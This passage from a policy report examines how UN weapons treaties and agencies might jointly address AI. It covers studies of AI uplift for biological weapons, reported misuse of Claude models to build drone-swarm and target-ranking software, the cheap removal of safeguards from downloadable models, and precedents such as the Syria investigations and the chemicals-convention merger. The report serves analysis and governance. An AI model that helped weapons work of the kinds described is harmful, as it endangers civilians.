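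Another hope, which the OPCW's experts shared, is that coordination will produce standards that companies adopt without a treaty. The European Union has tried something similar with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers are meant to assess four risks by default, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most large American developers had signed by January 2026, according to Bruun and colleagues, but Meta had refused and no Chinese company had endorsed it. The code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to meet obligations under the EU's binding AI Act, whereas a UN working group's standards would have no such law behind them.

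The Australia Group, an informal arrangement that began in 1985 and now has more than forty members, is better evidence for the optimists. Its members keep common lists of chemical and biological goods that need an export licence, and each government applies the lists through its own customs service. No treaty created the group, yet it has done a good deal to fill gaps in both rules and enforcement. It works because the members broadly agree and already had the power to stop shipments. But a body representing all four treaties would include governments that regard the Australia Group as an unfair restriction on trade.

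Joint bodies can also enforce rules if someone gives them the authority. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint investigation by the OPCW and the UN to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The investigators named those responsible for several attacks. Their work ended in 2017, after Russia vetoed an extension.

A coordinating group can therefore do more than share information if its members already agree and have their own powers, or if the Security Council supplies the powers. A joint group on AI across all four treaties should not count on either condition.

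### A model that answers chemists and biologists alike

A general-purpose AI model may answer sensitive questions in both chemistry and biology. Many of the facts in its answers are also in libraries and on websites, so researchers measure any danger the model adds as "uplift", the difference between what people achieve with the model and what they achieve with the internet alone.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public laboratory trial so far. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) of the time, with the companies' safety filters off. For eight weeks the participants worked without human guidance on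 five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

That difference is not statistically significant, and with only nine finishers the trial could hardly have detected a moderate effect. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The team later added a pooled analysis, which estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times for a typical task, but that range also includes no benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

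The effect was much larger when people worked only at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models alone often did even better, so the novices were not getting the best out of them. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice problems, which made up most of the sets, so the average depends heavily on a few individuals.

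The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar for planning. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reported that non-experts who used AI to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one (2.8 to 7.9). Odds ratios overstate the difference in success rates when success is common, and writing a feasible plan does not show that someone could carry it out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also concluded that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

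Hong's and Zhang's teams both tested models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. Most evidence on newer models comes from their developers. The American company Anthropic judged in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model could, without safeguards, "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September it found that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

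The company also rewrote that second threshold. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make novel weapons and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The verdict might have been different under the old wording. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, pointed to the company's dependence on labor-intensive tests.

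Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a narrower trial, which tested whether the company's new model helped a novice plan the reconstruction of one virus more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, did. The trial was small and involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. A company can reasonably compare a new model with its rivals when deciding whether to release it. But if every developer does so, each release can look like a small step while the total help available to a novice keeps growing. No company is responsible for tracking that total, but an expert group serving several treaties could do it.

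There is less evidence on chemical weapons. The OPCW group cited an experiment in which researchers altered a drug-discovery model to generate tens of thousands of molecules predicted to be highly toxic. The model was a specialised tool, and predicting that a molecule is toxic falls far short of producing a usable weapon. Nobody seems to have published a chemical equivalent of the 153-person trial. A joint group could at least ask why, and ask governments with suitable laboratories to run one.

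It could also help diplomats argue from the same facts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked expert forecasters and specialists what Hong and colleagues' trial implied for the risk of an outbreak. They thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Their estimates of the risk moved into a much narrower range once they had seen the actual results and each other's forecasts. This is direct evidence that sharing results reduces disagreement about this particular risk, though forecasters can converge on a wrong answer, and governments have interests that forecasters do not.

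Rules against the misuse of such a model already exist. The CWC and the BWC forbid governments from helping anyone make chemical or biological weapons and require them to apply the bans to people on their territory. The NPT forbids its non-nuclear parties from seeking help in making nuclear weapons. Security Council resolution 1540, from 2004, requires every state to have laws that stop terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The CCW adds no relevant rules. But none of these instruments specifically requires an AI developer to test a model before release or to block dangerous answers.

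Information is also missing, including some that no treaty body can obtain. Volz's New York Times story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, reported that Anthropic had shut down several biological research projects that were using its models this year. The company could not determine whether the work was legitimate, because research that leads to vaccines can also help someone engineer a dangerous pathogen. A health ministry might recognise the laboratory involved from its licence. A joint group could extend the OPCW experts' planned list of warning signs to biology and give companies a list of national contacts who can check such cases, but it could not require companies to call them.

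Models that anyone can download are a harder problem. AISI found that users can cheaply remove the safeguards from these models and that developers cannot patch the models afterwards. A contact list would not help with a model that runs on a private computer.

### A laboratory that customers run from abroad

A cloud laboratory's customer, its robots and the company that runs it may be in three different countries. The CWC and the BWC would both forbid the customer to make a weapon in the laboratory, and would oblige the host country to stop it, but detecting the work would be difficult. CWC declarations depend mainly on which chemicals a site handles and in what quantities, so a laboratory that makes a few grams of many substances would usually have nothing to declare. BWC parties exchange reports on certain high-security and defence laboratories, but these would cover few commercial ones.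 The CCW does not cover this work, and the NPT would matter only if it were nuclear.

The OPCW group thought that controls inside the digital system could become an important addition to monitoring purchases. Providers themselves would have to check who customers are and why they want access, log the jobs they submit, and screen requests for prohibited substances. According to SIPRI work on export controls that the group cited, a cloud laboratory can send both goods and technical knowledge across a border without anyone travelling.

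Coordination has more to offer here than in the other three cases, because one building can house both chemistry and biology, and the same provider would otherwise have to deal with two treaty processes. RAND's count of cloud laboratory organisations is a starting point for a shared register. Officials concerned with biology would also need something like the list of software vendors that the OPCW's experts recommended. A joint staff group could keep a single list and write one set of advice on checking customers. A provider that ignored the advice would face no penalty unless its own government imposed one.

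### Targeting software that leaves the last word to a person

A military can also use AI to find and rank targets while an officer approves each strike. Two cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) show how close such software can come to an autonomous weapon.

In one case, a small team of freelancers in Russia used the company's Claude models to build software for a swarm of attack drones. The team designed the swarm so that a model on board could choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval, which is plainly the GGE's subject. In the other, a user in China built a suite of about 16 modules that analysed an opponent's radars and missile sites, ranked them by value and vulnerability, and worked out which aircraft should jam which target. Partway through the project the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.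 The GGE's work would not cover this software, because it planned attacks but left a commander to decide whether to launch them.

The CWC and the BWC would matter only if the plan involved chemical or biological weapons, which they already ban. The NPT does not regulate how its five nuclear-armed members select targets. The general laws of war apply to any attack, whatever software an officer used. Some governments think those laws are enough, while others want specific rules, for instance on how much time and information an officer must have before approving a strike. The test cannot settle that dispute, but it does show that the dispute is over rules, which the four treaty bodies would not create by pooling their knowledge.

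There is a smaller information gap. In 2024, 73 states sent the Secretary-General their views on autonomous weapons. Only 31 sent views on other military uses of AI in 2025, and Bruun and colleagues took this as a sign that governments have less developed positions on those uses. Governments could usefully compare how they review targeting software before their forces adopt it, and they would not need the OPCW or the IAEA to do so.

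### Nuclear command in a state outside the NPT

India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons outside the NPT, though some parties dispute whether the withdrawal North Korea announced in 2003 was valid. If one of these countries used AI to interpret missile warnings, the CWC, the BWC and the CCW would not apply, since none of those treaties covers nuclear weapons. The IAEA's work in these countries concerns nuclear material and facilities.

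Having the state join the NPT would not realistically solve the problem. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a device before 1967, so a nuclear-armed state would have to give up its weapons before joining. The treaty also does not govern the command systems of its five nuclear-armed members. Even if every country belonged and every secretariat shared its files, no binding rule would stop a government from relying on software in a nuclear crisis.

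Appeals on this subject have therefore gone directly to nuclear-armed states. In his 2025 report on military AI, Guterres urged all of them, including the four outside the NPT, to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on nuclear use. A joint group could collect governments' statements and compare their wording, but any useful technical talks would have to be among the nuclear-armed states.

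| | Model that answers chemistry and biology questions | Laboratory run from abroad | Targeting software with human approval | Nuclear command outside the NPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWC | Bans the weapon and help in making it | Bans the weapon; small sites rarely have anything to declare | Applies only to chemical weapons | Does not apply |
| BWC | Bans the weapon and help in making it; no scientific body | Bans the weapon; no inspectors | Applies only to biological weapons | Does not apply |
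| CCW | Does not apply | Does not apply | No specific rule; outside the GGE's subject | Does not apply |
| NPT | Bars non-nuclear parties from seeking help with weapons | Applies only to nuclear work | Does not apply | Does not bind the state or cover command systems |
| What is missing | Information, companies, a rule for developers, enforcement | Information, companies, enforcement | Mainly a rule, if existing law is not enough | A rule, then participants and enforcement |
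| What a joint group could do alone | Pool evidence, agree warning signs, list contacts | Keep one register, write common advice | Very little | Almost nothing |

### The UN's line between civilian and military AI

The first two cases involve commercial products and the last two involve armed forces. The UN handles the two subjects in separate processes, which affects where a joint group could get evidence and who would listen to the group.

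In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed, without a vote, on the terms of two new bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts. It has 40 members from different regions, whom the Assembly appointed early in 2026. Its reports should be useful to governments but may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its agenda includes unequal access to AI, open-source models, safe and trustworthy systems, and human oversight. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first full session for July 2026 in Geneva, alongside a UN technology summit. The United States rejected the Dialogue before it began, arguing that centralised global governance would stifle innovation, and did not attend the launch.

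Bruun and colleagues explain that the mandates of both bodies cover only non-military uses of AI. Autonomous weapons, targeting software and nuclear command are therefore outside their scope and remain subjects for the CCW, the First Committee and the Geneva exchanges on military AI.

Civilian and military uses are hard to separate in practice. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the Russian drone team, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work, so the same model served both purposes. Governments could reasonably disagree about whether the panel may study a state weapons laboratory's use of a commercial model, since the model is civilian but the laboratory is not. A terrorist who asks a chatbot about pathogens is an easier case because no armed force is involved. The panel could assess that risk within its mandate, and the EU's code already tells developers to assess it.

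That leaves the expertise divided. The panel can judge what AI models are capable of, but specialists in chemical and biological weapons work mostly with the disarmament bodies, which the UN treats as part of its security work. A joint expert group could bring the panel's findings to the CWC and BWC processes and tell the panel which capabilities would matter most for a weapon. The panel could not advise treaty parties on what to do, because its mandate is non-prescriptive. The Global Dialogue's mandate would not allow an OPCW official to raise autonomous weapons, but it would probably cover a warning from the official that commercial models can help people make toxins.

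## Choosing a form: cooperation between secretariats

Many of the gaps a joint group could help to close are gaps in information, and international officials already hold much of that information. In its lightest form, the group would let staff of the OPCW, the IAEA, UNODA and the BWC and CCW support units share this information without any government having to join a new body. UN and treaty staff have tried several versions of this since 2005, mostly in counter-terrorism and in Syria.

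### What the existing agreements allow

The OPCW and the IAEA each have a relationship agreement with the UN, a short treaty on how the agency and the UN deal with each other. The IAEA's agreement took effect on 14 November 1957 and is printed in *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959). It calls for the "fullest and promptest exchange" of appropriate information and a close working relationship between the IAEA and UN staffs, and it allows them to lend each other personnel. The OPCW and the UN signed theirs in October 2000, and the General Assembly approved it the following year in *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Organization for the Prohibition* (2001).

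Under the UN's agreements with the IAEA and the OPCW, the head of each agency may speak but not vote in the General Assembly's committees, and the Secretary-General may do the same in the agencies' governing bodies. The UN may also propose items for those bodies' agendas. The IAEA's director general must put a proposed item on the provisional agenda of an appropriate body, while the head of the OPCW need only bring it to an appropriate body's attention. Governments then decide what to do with it.

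A new formal agreement would be slow to arrange. According to the OPCW, its Executive Council concludes agreements with other organisations, but the annual conference must approve them first. However, the UN Secretary-General and the OPCW's director-general may add supplementary arrangements and practical measures to the existing UN-OPCW agreement on their own authority, and the IAEA's agreement with the UN has a similar clause. The Secretary-General and the heads of the OPCW and IAEA could therefore start a staff group on AI by exchanging letters.

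The support units for the BWC and the CCW are a harder case. UNODA houses them, so the Secretary-General could probably send their officials to a meeting, but a treaty party that disliked the group could complain that the staff had exceeded their tasks. It would be safer to let the units attend as part of UNODA's delegation and ask them to report back on what they heard.

The agreements also link each agency to the UN but not to the other agencies. The IAEA must inform the UN before it signs a formal agreement with any other intergovernmental organisation, which is one reason to let UNODA convene the group. The agreements do not oblige an agency to work outside its mandate or hand over confidential files. The OPCW and the UN must agree separately on who pays for each joint activity.

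### Twenty years of counter-terrorism work

The Secretary-General created a Counter-Terrorism Implementation Task Force in 2005 to coordinate the UN's scattered work on terrorism. The IAEA chaired its working group on weapons of mass destruction, and the OPCW co-chaired it. Santori (2017), in *Ensuring Effective Interagency Interoperability and Coordinated Communication*, described the group's main project, which began in 2015. The IAEA coordinates the international response to a nuclear or radiological emergency, but no agency has that job for a chemical or biological attack.

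Nineteen organisations took part, including UNODA, the BWC's support unit and the World Health Organization (WHO), but not the CCW's unit. They wrote three attack scenarios and sent each agency a questionnaire asking how it would respond. They also compiled a glossary of more than 60 terms, because chemists, health officials and aid workers often used the same word differently. It recorded how each agency understood a term and was not binding. In January 2017, 27 people from 15 of the organisations spent three days in The Hague rehearsing a joint response to a fictional attack.

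An OPCW official, Joseph Ballard, presented the results to BWC delegates in Geneva in August 2018 (Ballard, 2018, in *Project Update*). This is a useful small precedent because one treaty's staff briefed the parties to another without having to amend a mandate.

The exercise produced 18 recommendations, but progress then slowed, and the last phase did not begin until January 2022. By its end in December 2023, according to McGrath, who works for the OPCW, three workshops had produced a network of named contacts, an inventory of what each agency could send to an emergency, and an optional checklist for joint deployments. The participants had discussed but not finished formal agreements between their organisations. McGrath concluded that the cooperation still needed regular dialogue and arrangements that were easier to sustain.

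The project took nine years. That may be tolerable for emergency procedures, which change slowly, but a group working on AI at that pace would spend much of its time describing models no longer in use.

By then the UN Global Counter-Terrorism Coordination Compact, which Guterres launched in February 2018, had succeeded the task force. It now has 46 members and observers in eight working groups. The group on emerging threats covers weapons of mass destruction. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, chairs it, and UNODA, the OPCW and a UN crime research institute are vice-chairs, according to the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's *The Largest UN Counter-Terrorism Framework Explained* (2025). The IAEA, which chaired the earlier group, is now only an "ad-hoc" observer.

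The emerging threats group met four times in 2024. It discussed chemical emergency exercises in Africa, support for the BWC, the financing of weapons of mass destruction and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's *UNOCT 2024 inputs* (2025). The group invited the experts who help the Security Council with resolution 1540 to every meeting. AI was not on the office's list of topics, although terrorists' use of it would fall within the group's remit. Adding AI to a quarterly agenda would take fewer resources than any other joint work on AI available to the OPCW and UNODA.

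*Beyond Incremental Reform* (Praxl-Tabuchi, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026), which drew on discussions with more than 100 people from governments, civil society and the UN, is more critical of the compact. Participation is voluntary, members' commitments are not binding, and the compact cannot settle serious disagreements between members. Agencies that had already worked together cooperated most, and the others rarely began to. In June 2025 the UN did not extend the contract of the compact secretariat's full-time head, and merged the job into a team that organises regional conferences.

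Praxl-Tabuchi and colleagues care most about human rights, which the compact handles badly, so their criticism applies less to technical exchanges between inspectors. Their point about existing partnerships still applies. The OPCW and the IAEA have worked together since the time of the task force, and a group of five offices is more likely to do useful work than one of 46. But what happened to the secretariat's leader suggests that whoever designs the group should ask at the start who will be paid to organise its meetings.

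### The UN's own group on AI

The UN system also has a working group on AI. It belongs to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, which brings together the heads of UN agencies. The International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO lead the group, and more than 40 UN bodies take part. Two of the board's committees asked the group to survey the rules and institutions that the UN could apply to AI, which led to the board's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024).

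The members pooled examples of their instruments, which the paper recommended presenting to governments as a single toolbox. It also recommended hiring more AI specialists and expanding the websites that track AI policies. The board welcomed the paper, which also informed the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

The paper listed autonomous weapons as a risk of AI, but the group was not designed for arms control. The IAEA has a seat on the Chief Executives Board, whose predecessor it agreed to join in 1957, but the OPCW does not. A meeting of 40 agencies is a poor place to discuss how someone might misuse a chemistry model.

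The board could help with a more routine matter, the secretariats' own use of AI. When the paper came out, a task force under the board's management committee was preparing a model policy on how UN organisations should use AI. The OPCW's experts want a secure internal chatbot, and the IAEA already uses machine learning on inspection images. Both could borrow rules on procurement and data from other agencies and concentrate on the problems specific to inspection.

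### Joint operations in Syria

In Syria, UN and OPCW staff not only exchanged information but also worked together under three arrangements, one of them much older than the war.

| | Secretary-General's mechanism | OPCW–UN Joint Mission | Joint Investigative Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set it up | General Assembly, 1987; Security Council endorsement, 1988 | OPCW Executive Council and Security Council, 2013 | Security Council, 2015 |
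| Task | Find out whether someone has used chemical or biological weapons | Oversee the removal and destruction of Syria's declared chemical weapons | Identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria |
| OPCW's part | Inspectors and laboratories, on request | Inspection and verification | Evidence from its fact-finding mission |
| UN's part | Leadership and a list of experts whom governments nominate | Security, transport and contact with the warring parties | A three-person leadership panel and investigators |
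| Result | Confirmed in September 2013 that someone had used sarin near Damascus | About 1,300 tonnes of chemicals left Syria by June 2014 | Blamed the government for four attacks and Islamic State for two |
| Status | Still available; no permanent inspectors | Ended in September 2014; the OPCW continued alone | Ended in November 2017 after Russian vetoes |

The Secretary-General's mechanism allows any UN member to report a suspected attack. Syria had not yet joined the CWC when investigators arrived in August 2013, so the OPCW could not send inspectors under the treaty. However, its relationship agreement with the UN requires the OPCW to put its resources at the Secretary-General's disposal, if he asks, when the alleged use involves a country outside the convention. OPCW inspectors and WHO specialists joined the team. The team had authority to establish whether someone had used chemical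 weapons, but not who had used them.

The Joint Mission followed within weeks, after the United States and Russia agreed on a plan and Syria accepted it. It needed Syria's cooperation for almost everything, including an agreement on the mission's legal status, which appears in *Chapter II. Treaties concerning the legal status of the United Nations*, part of the UN's legal yearbook for 2014. The division of labour worked because each organisation supplied something the other lacked. But the staff could remove only what Syria had declared, and OPCW inspectors later found serious gaps in the declaration.

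The Joint Investigative Mechanism had the most sensitive task. The OPCW's fact-finding mission first established that an attack had probably involved chemical weapons, and the joint investigators then worked out who was responsible. The Security Council renewed their mandate in 2016. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and the investigators blamed the Syrian government. Russia disputed their methods and vetoed three proposals to extend their work between 24 October and 17 November 2017.

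In June 2018 the CWC's parties voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and it set up its own team. Unlike the earlier investigation, which depended on the Security Council, the team was not open to a veto because it belonged to a single treaty with majority voting. This is an argument against making a joint body solely responsible for any important task. If a joint AI group collapsed, each member should be able to carry on with its own part.

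Russia has also challenged the Secretary-General's mechanism. In November 2021 it asked the First Committee to support a review of how the mechanism works. The committee rejected the draft by 64 votes to 31, with 77 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves 60 Texts, Rejects 1*. An arrangement under the Secretary-General's authority may avoid a veto, but its supporters may still have to defend it decades after its creation.

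The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism matters to a group on AI because it is the only standing international means of investigating an alleged biological attack, apart from a complaint to the Security Council. If someone used AI to plan such an attack, investigators might need to read the logs of a chatbot or an automated laboratory. UNODA maintains the mechanism's list of experts and could ask governments to nominate people with those skills, without needing a new body.

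### What the UNIDIR centre could supply

A staff group would need somebody to follow the research, draft papers and maintain shared documents between meetings. UNIDIR may be able to do some of this. On 17 June 2026 it launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva (UNIDIR (2026)). In *A new home for AI governance* (2026), UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said the aim was better coordination rather than a single framework for all AI.

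The centre plans research on AI agents, biosecurity and the spread of weapons, and a lexicon of AI security terms. According to UNIDIR, its subjects include weapons of mass destruction and the testing of AI systems, and its forum is open to companies. The forum may be the centre's most useful contribution, because treaty staff often lack regular contact with AI developers. An OPCW official could use it to ask several companies at once how they detect suspicious chemistry questions, without the OPCW appearing to regulate them.

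Besides Geiss, UNIDIR lists a team of eight at the centre, all from its security and technology programme. They include a research assistant, a fellow and a recent graduate, so much of the chemical, biological and nuclear expertise would have to come from elsewhere in the institute or from the agencies. As a research body, the centre would probably also have to rely on public information, because inspectors could not share governments' confidential declarations with it. Just Security concluded that the centre could provide a stable home for discussion of military AI but could not replace a process among governments.

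### What staff could do about AI, and where they would have to stop

The most obvious joint task is monitoring new research. One agency could follow tests of whether chatbots help novices while another follows automated laboratories, and together they could circulate a short note every few months. The agencies could also compare problems in their own work. In *A Critical Juncture*, a memo for a G7 partnership against weapons of mass destruction, Vestergaard (2025) warned that AI could help people falsify nuclear safeguards data and forge test results and certificates. OPCW and IAEA staff could build a set of forged documents and images and test whether each agency's software and inspectors notice them. They could do this without sharing real inspection data.

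In the 2024 Pact for the Future, UN members asked the Secretary-General to keep them informed about new and emerging technologies, according to UNODA. The findings could go into those updates as a section on AI and the weapons treaties, so governments would not have to negotiate a new mandate.

Joint briefings are easy to organise. At one held on the margins of the First Committee, Hong Li of the OPCW warned that large language models could enable people to make chemical weapons on their own. Tracy Brown of the IAEA explained how machine learning helps the agency notice unexpected movements of radioactive material, and the organisation that monitors nuclear tests presented software that identifies them, GovConExec reported. Most disarmament meetings cover only one kind of weapon, so hearing from all three agencies at once is a real gain, especially for small delegations. But nobody seems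 to have measured whether such events change what governments later do.

A glossary would help because, as Vestergaard also pointed out, people who write norms and standards for AI lack a shared vocabulary. Regulators who want a "human in the loop" rarely specify where in a chain of decisions the person should intervene. The phrase could mean an officer approving a strike in one treaty process and an inspector checking a flagged image in another. Staff could list those meanings side by side, as the counter-terrorism glossary did, but should not choose between them. CCW parties have spent years arguing over the word "lethal", and some would treat an official definition from UN staff as an attempt to decide the negotiation in advance.

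Governments decide which definitions and rules to adopt. Staff from different secretariats may also be unable to settle their own disagreements. For example, OPCW staff might judge that a new AI model poses a chemical weapons risk, while staff from the BWC's support unit think the evidence is too weak. No one would have authority over both, so the group could only publish both views or say nothing.

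Staff also have reasons to be cautious. The governments whose companies build the leading models pay a large share of these organisations' budgets, and an official who criticised a particular model could expect a complaint from an embassy. Staff would probably write a note that describes a risk in general terms, without naming models or companies. It would still be useful to a customs officer or a laboratory regulator, but less so to a minister deciding whether to restrict a product.

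### Scientific advisers working jointly

The main reason to consider a joint expert group as a middle option is that independent scientists can be blunter than officials. The chairs' meetings that the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters proposed would be a start, but chairs who meet once a year can do little more than exchange information. A stronger version would be a temporary panel with members from several fields, which would work on one question and report to the heads of all the organisations involved.

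One precedent is the Joint Group of Experts on the Scientific Aspects of Marine Environmental Protection (GESAMP), which has advised several UN organisations, including the IAEA and the International Maritime Organization, since 1969. The organisations sponsor the group and bring it questions, and its members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. GESAMP has lasted because marine pollution concerns shipping, fisheries and nuclear agencies alike. An AI model that helps both chemists and biologists is a similar shared problem, though governments are far more secretive about weapons than about marine pollution.

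Finding members would be easy for some treaties and awkward for others. The OPCW has its Scientific Advisory Board. The IAEA's director general has a Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, whose members know about inspections but not necessarily about AI. The CCW has no equivalent, and its parties would probably object to outside scientists assessing autonomous weapons while the parties are still trying to write an instrument. A first panel could leave autonomous weapons out.

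The UN's new scientific panel on AI could supply the missing knowledge of the technology. The IAEA's 1957 agreement allows it to consult UN expert bodies through the Secretary-General, with his approval, and a footnote gives the UN's committee on the effects of radiation as an example. The clause looks broad enough to cover a question to the AI panel such as how far inspectors can trust image-screening software. That question would also be civilian enough to fall within the panel's mandate.

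The Chief Executives Board's white paper argued that assessments by independent experts from several disciplines give an issue legitimacy and help governments agree on what to do. The claim about agreement is optimistic, since the OPCW's AI group agreed its recommendations by consensus and the CWC's parties have still not publicly taken them up. Experts are also slower than staff. A panel that meets three times a year will always be somewhat behind the newest models, so it is best suited to subjects that change less quickly, such as how to measure the help a model gives or which missing laboratory skills still hold people back. Staff could watch new releases and alert the panel when its conclusions looked out of date.

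Biology is the weak point, because the BWC still has no scientific body. The Secretary-General could invite biologists from national academies in the meantime. Their science might be as good as such a body's, but any government that disliked their findings could truthfully say that the BWC's parties had never asked for their advice.

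## Choosing a form: a joint group of governments

A group whose members the BWC's parties had chosen themselves would not face that complaint. In the heaviest form of joint working group, the parties to each treaty would pick governments to represent them, and those governments would negotiate recommendations for all the treaties. Arms control seems to have no example of such a group. The closest example is in environmental law, where shared management of three treaties on chemicals and waste was first suggested in 2002 and was in place by 2013.

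### How three chemicals treaties came together

The Basel Convention controls shipments of hazardous waste across borders. The Rotterdam Convention lets a country refuse imports of certain dangerous chemicals and pesticides after learning about the risks. The Stockholm Convention bans or restricts chemicals that stay in the environment for years, such as DDT. One pesticide can come under all three, because Stockholm restricts making and using it, Rotterdam covers trade in it, and Basel covers old stocks shipped abroad for disposal.

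*Lessons Learned from the BRS Conventions Synergies Process* (Boljkovac, Schally and Dodds, 2026) traces the project to February 2002, when the governing council of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) encouraged treaty secretariats with overlapping work to cooperate. The council acknowledged that UNEP did not govern the treaties. Each is governed by its own conference of the parties, the regular meeting of its member governments. In 2005, governments under each of the three treaties separately agreed to explore the idea and asked for studies of the possible benefits.

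The Stockholm parties proposed a joint working group in May 2006. The Rotterdam parties agreed in October and the Basel parties before the end of the year. Because each conference adopted its own decision, the group had a mandate from all three treaties and reported to all three. SAICM's *Recommendation of the Ad Hoc Joint Working Group* (2008), a document from a UN-backed policy framework on chemicals, describes the group's task as preparing joint recommendations on cooperation for the three conferences.

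The group had 45 members, 15 from each convention, so the treaties had equal weight whatever their size. It met in Helsinki in March 2007, in Vienna that December and in Rome in March 2008, according to *Review of the arrangements adopted pursuant to the “Synergies Decisions”* (Risby and Amador, 2013). Chile, China and Finland chaired the first meeting together, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute that follows environmental negotiations. The members spent that meeting on principles and on what governments needed at home. They had a report in which the Stockholm Convention's president stressed that cooperation must bring clear benefits and respect the authority of each conference.

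In Rome the members agreed on every recommendation in their chairs' paper. They proposed that the secretariats share legal, financial, fundraising, information and computing services. The scientific committees would tell each other which chemicals they were discussing, and the three conferences would coordinate their meetings. The members asked UNEP to study the cost of having one person run all three secretariats and left the decision to the conferences.

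They wrote their recommendation as a draft decision, so that each conference could adopt almost the same text. The Basel parties did so in June 2008, the Rotterdam parties in October 2008 and the Stockholm parties in May 2009. The new shared services began on a trial basis, and the three conferences agreed to meet at the same time and place to decide whether to keep them.

That meeting took place in Bali from 22 to 24 February 2010. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–26 February 2010* (2010) describes a long argument over the single head. India, Cuba and Argentina doubted that one official could serve three independent treaties, and preferred a coordinating committee. Kenya, Nigeria and Sudan supported a joint head. Some delegates feared that the result would be "one convention in practice". The parties compromised on a joint head for two years, with a review, and affirmed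 the legal autonomy of each treaty in the same decision. At the closing session Japan insisted on deleting the words "in real terms" from a promise that the changes would not raise costs. The presidents of the three conferences then together asked the parties to adopt the whole package, and the parties adopted it unanimously.

The working group had also antagonized some governments. Its 45 members had negotiated the details without observers, and some excluded governments suspected that UNEP's staff were behind the plan. A group small enough to write a common text will probably always face such suspicion. The Bali meeting partly addressed it, because every party could reopen the details there.

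The joint head, Jim Willis, a former American environmental official, started in April 2011. In February 2012, ten months before the deadline, he merged the secretariats that UNEP ran. The part of the Rotterdam secretariat that the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) ran from Rome stayed outside the merger. The parties endorsed the new structure in 2013.

### What the merger saved and what it achieved

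Risby and Amador carried out their review for the evaluation offices of UNEP and the FAO. In 2012 they interviewed officials, surveyed governments and visited Brazil, the Czech Republic and Uruguay. The merged secretariat estimated that it would save between $2.28 million and $2.55 million over 2012 and 2013 through measures including cutting two senior posts, giving up a floor of offices and travelling less. The reviewers could not check the figure because the secretariat gave them no baseline. Mexico had already asked for a comparison of what the old and new structures cost. For comparison, the programme of joint activities had a budget of about $6 million a year.

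The reviewers found no substantive evidence that the process had reduced people's exposure to hazardous chemicals. They also found that the reorganisation had delayed much of the technical work it was supposed to help. The secretariat was only a few months old at the time, and Risby and Amador recommended another evaluation in 2016. Moore Stephens, a British consultancy, did one that year. It interviewed 100 people, collected about 150 survey responses and made 40 recommendations, according to BRS Conventions' *2017 Review of arrangements*.

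Boljkovac and colleagues are more enthusiastic. They argue that shared posts protected each treaty from sudden funding cuts, and that small delegations gained most because they could attend one round of meetings instead of three. Both claims are plausible, but the evidence in the paper is mainly the conferences' own decisions and includes no measurements.

The joint structure could not resolve disputes within individual treaties. In 2017 cooperation between the conventions was well established, but the Rotterdam and Stockholm conferences both failed again to create a mechanism for dealing with countries that break the rules, as IISD reported. The Rotterdam parties created one by a vote in 2019, and the Stockholm parties created theirs in 2023. In 2008 the joint working group had suggested that the chairs of the three compliance committees might attend one another's meetings once all three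 committees existed. The committees held their first joint session on 19 June 2026, according to BRS Conventions' *Historic First Joint Session Brings Together Compliance Committees* (2026). Disputes inside individual treaties caused most of that 18-year delay.

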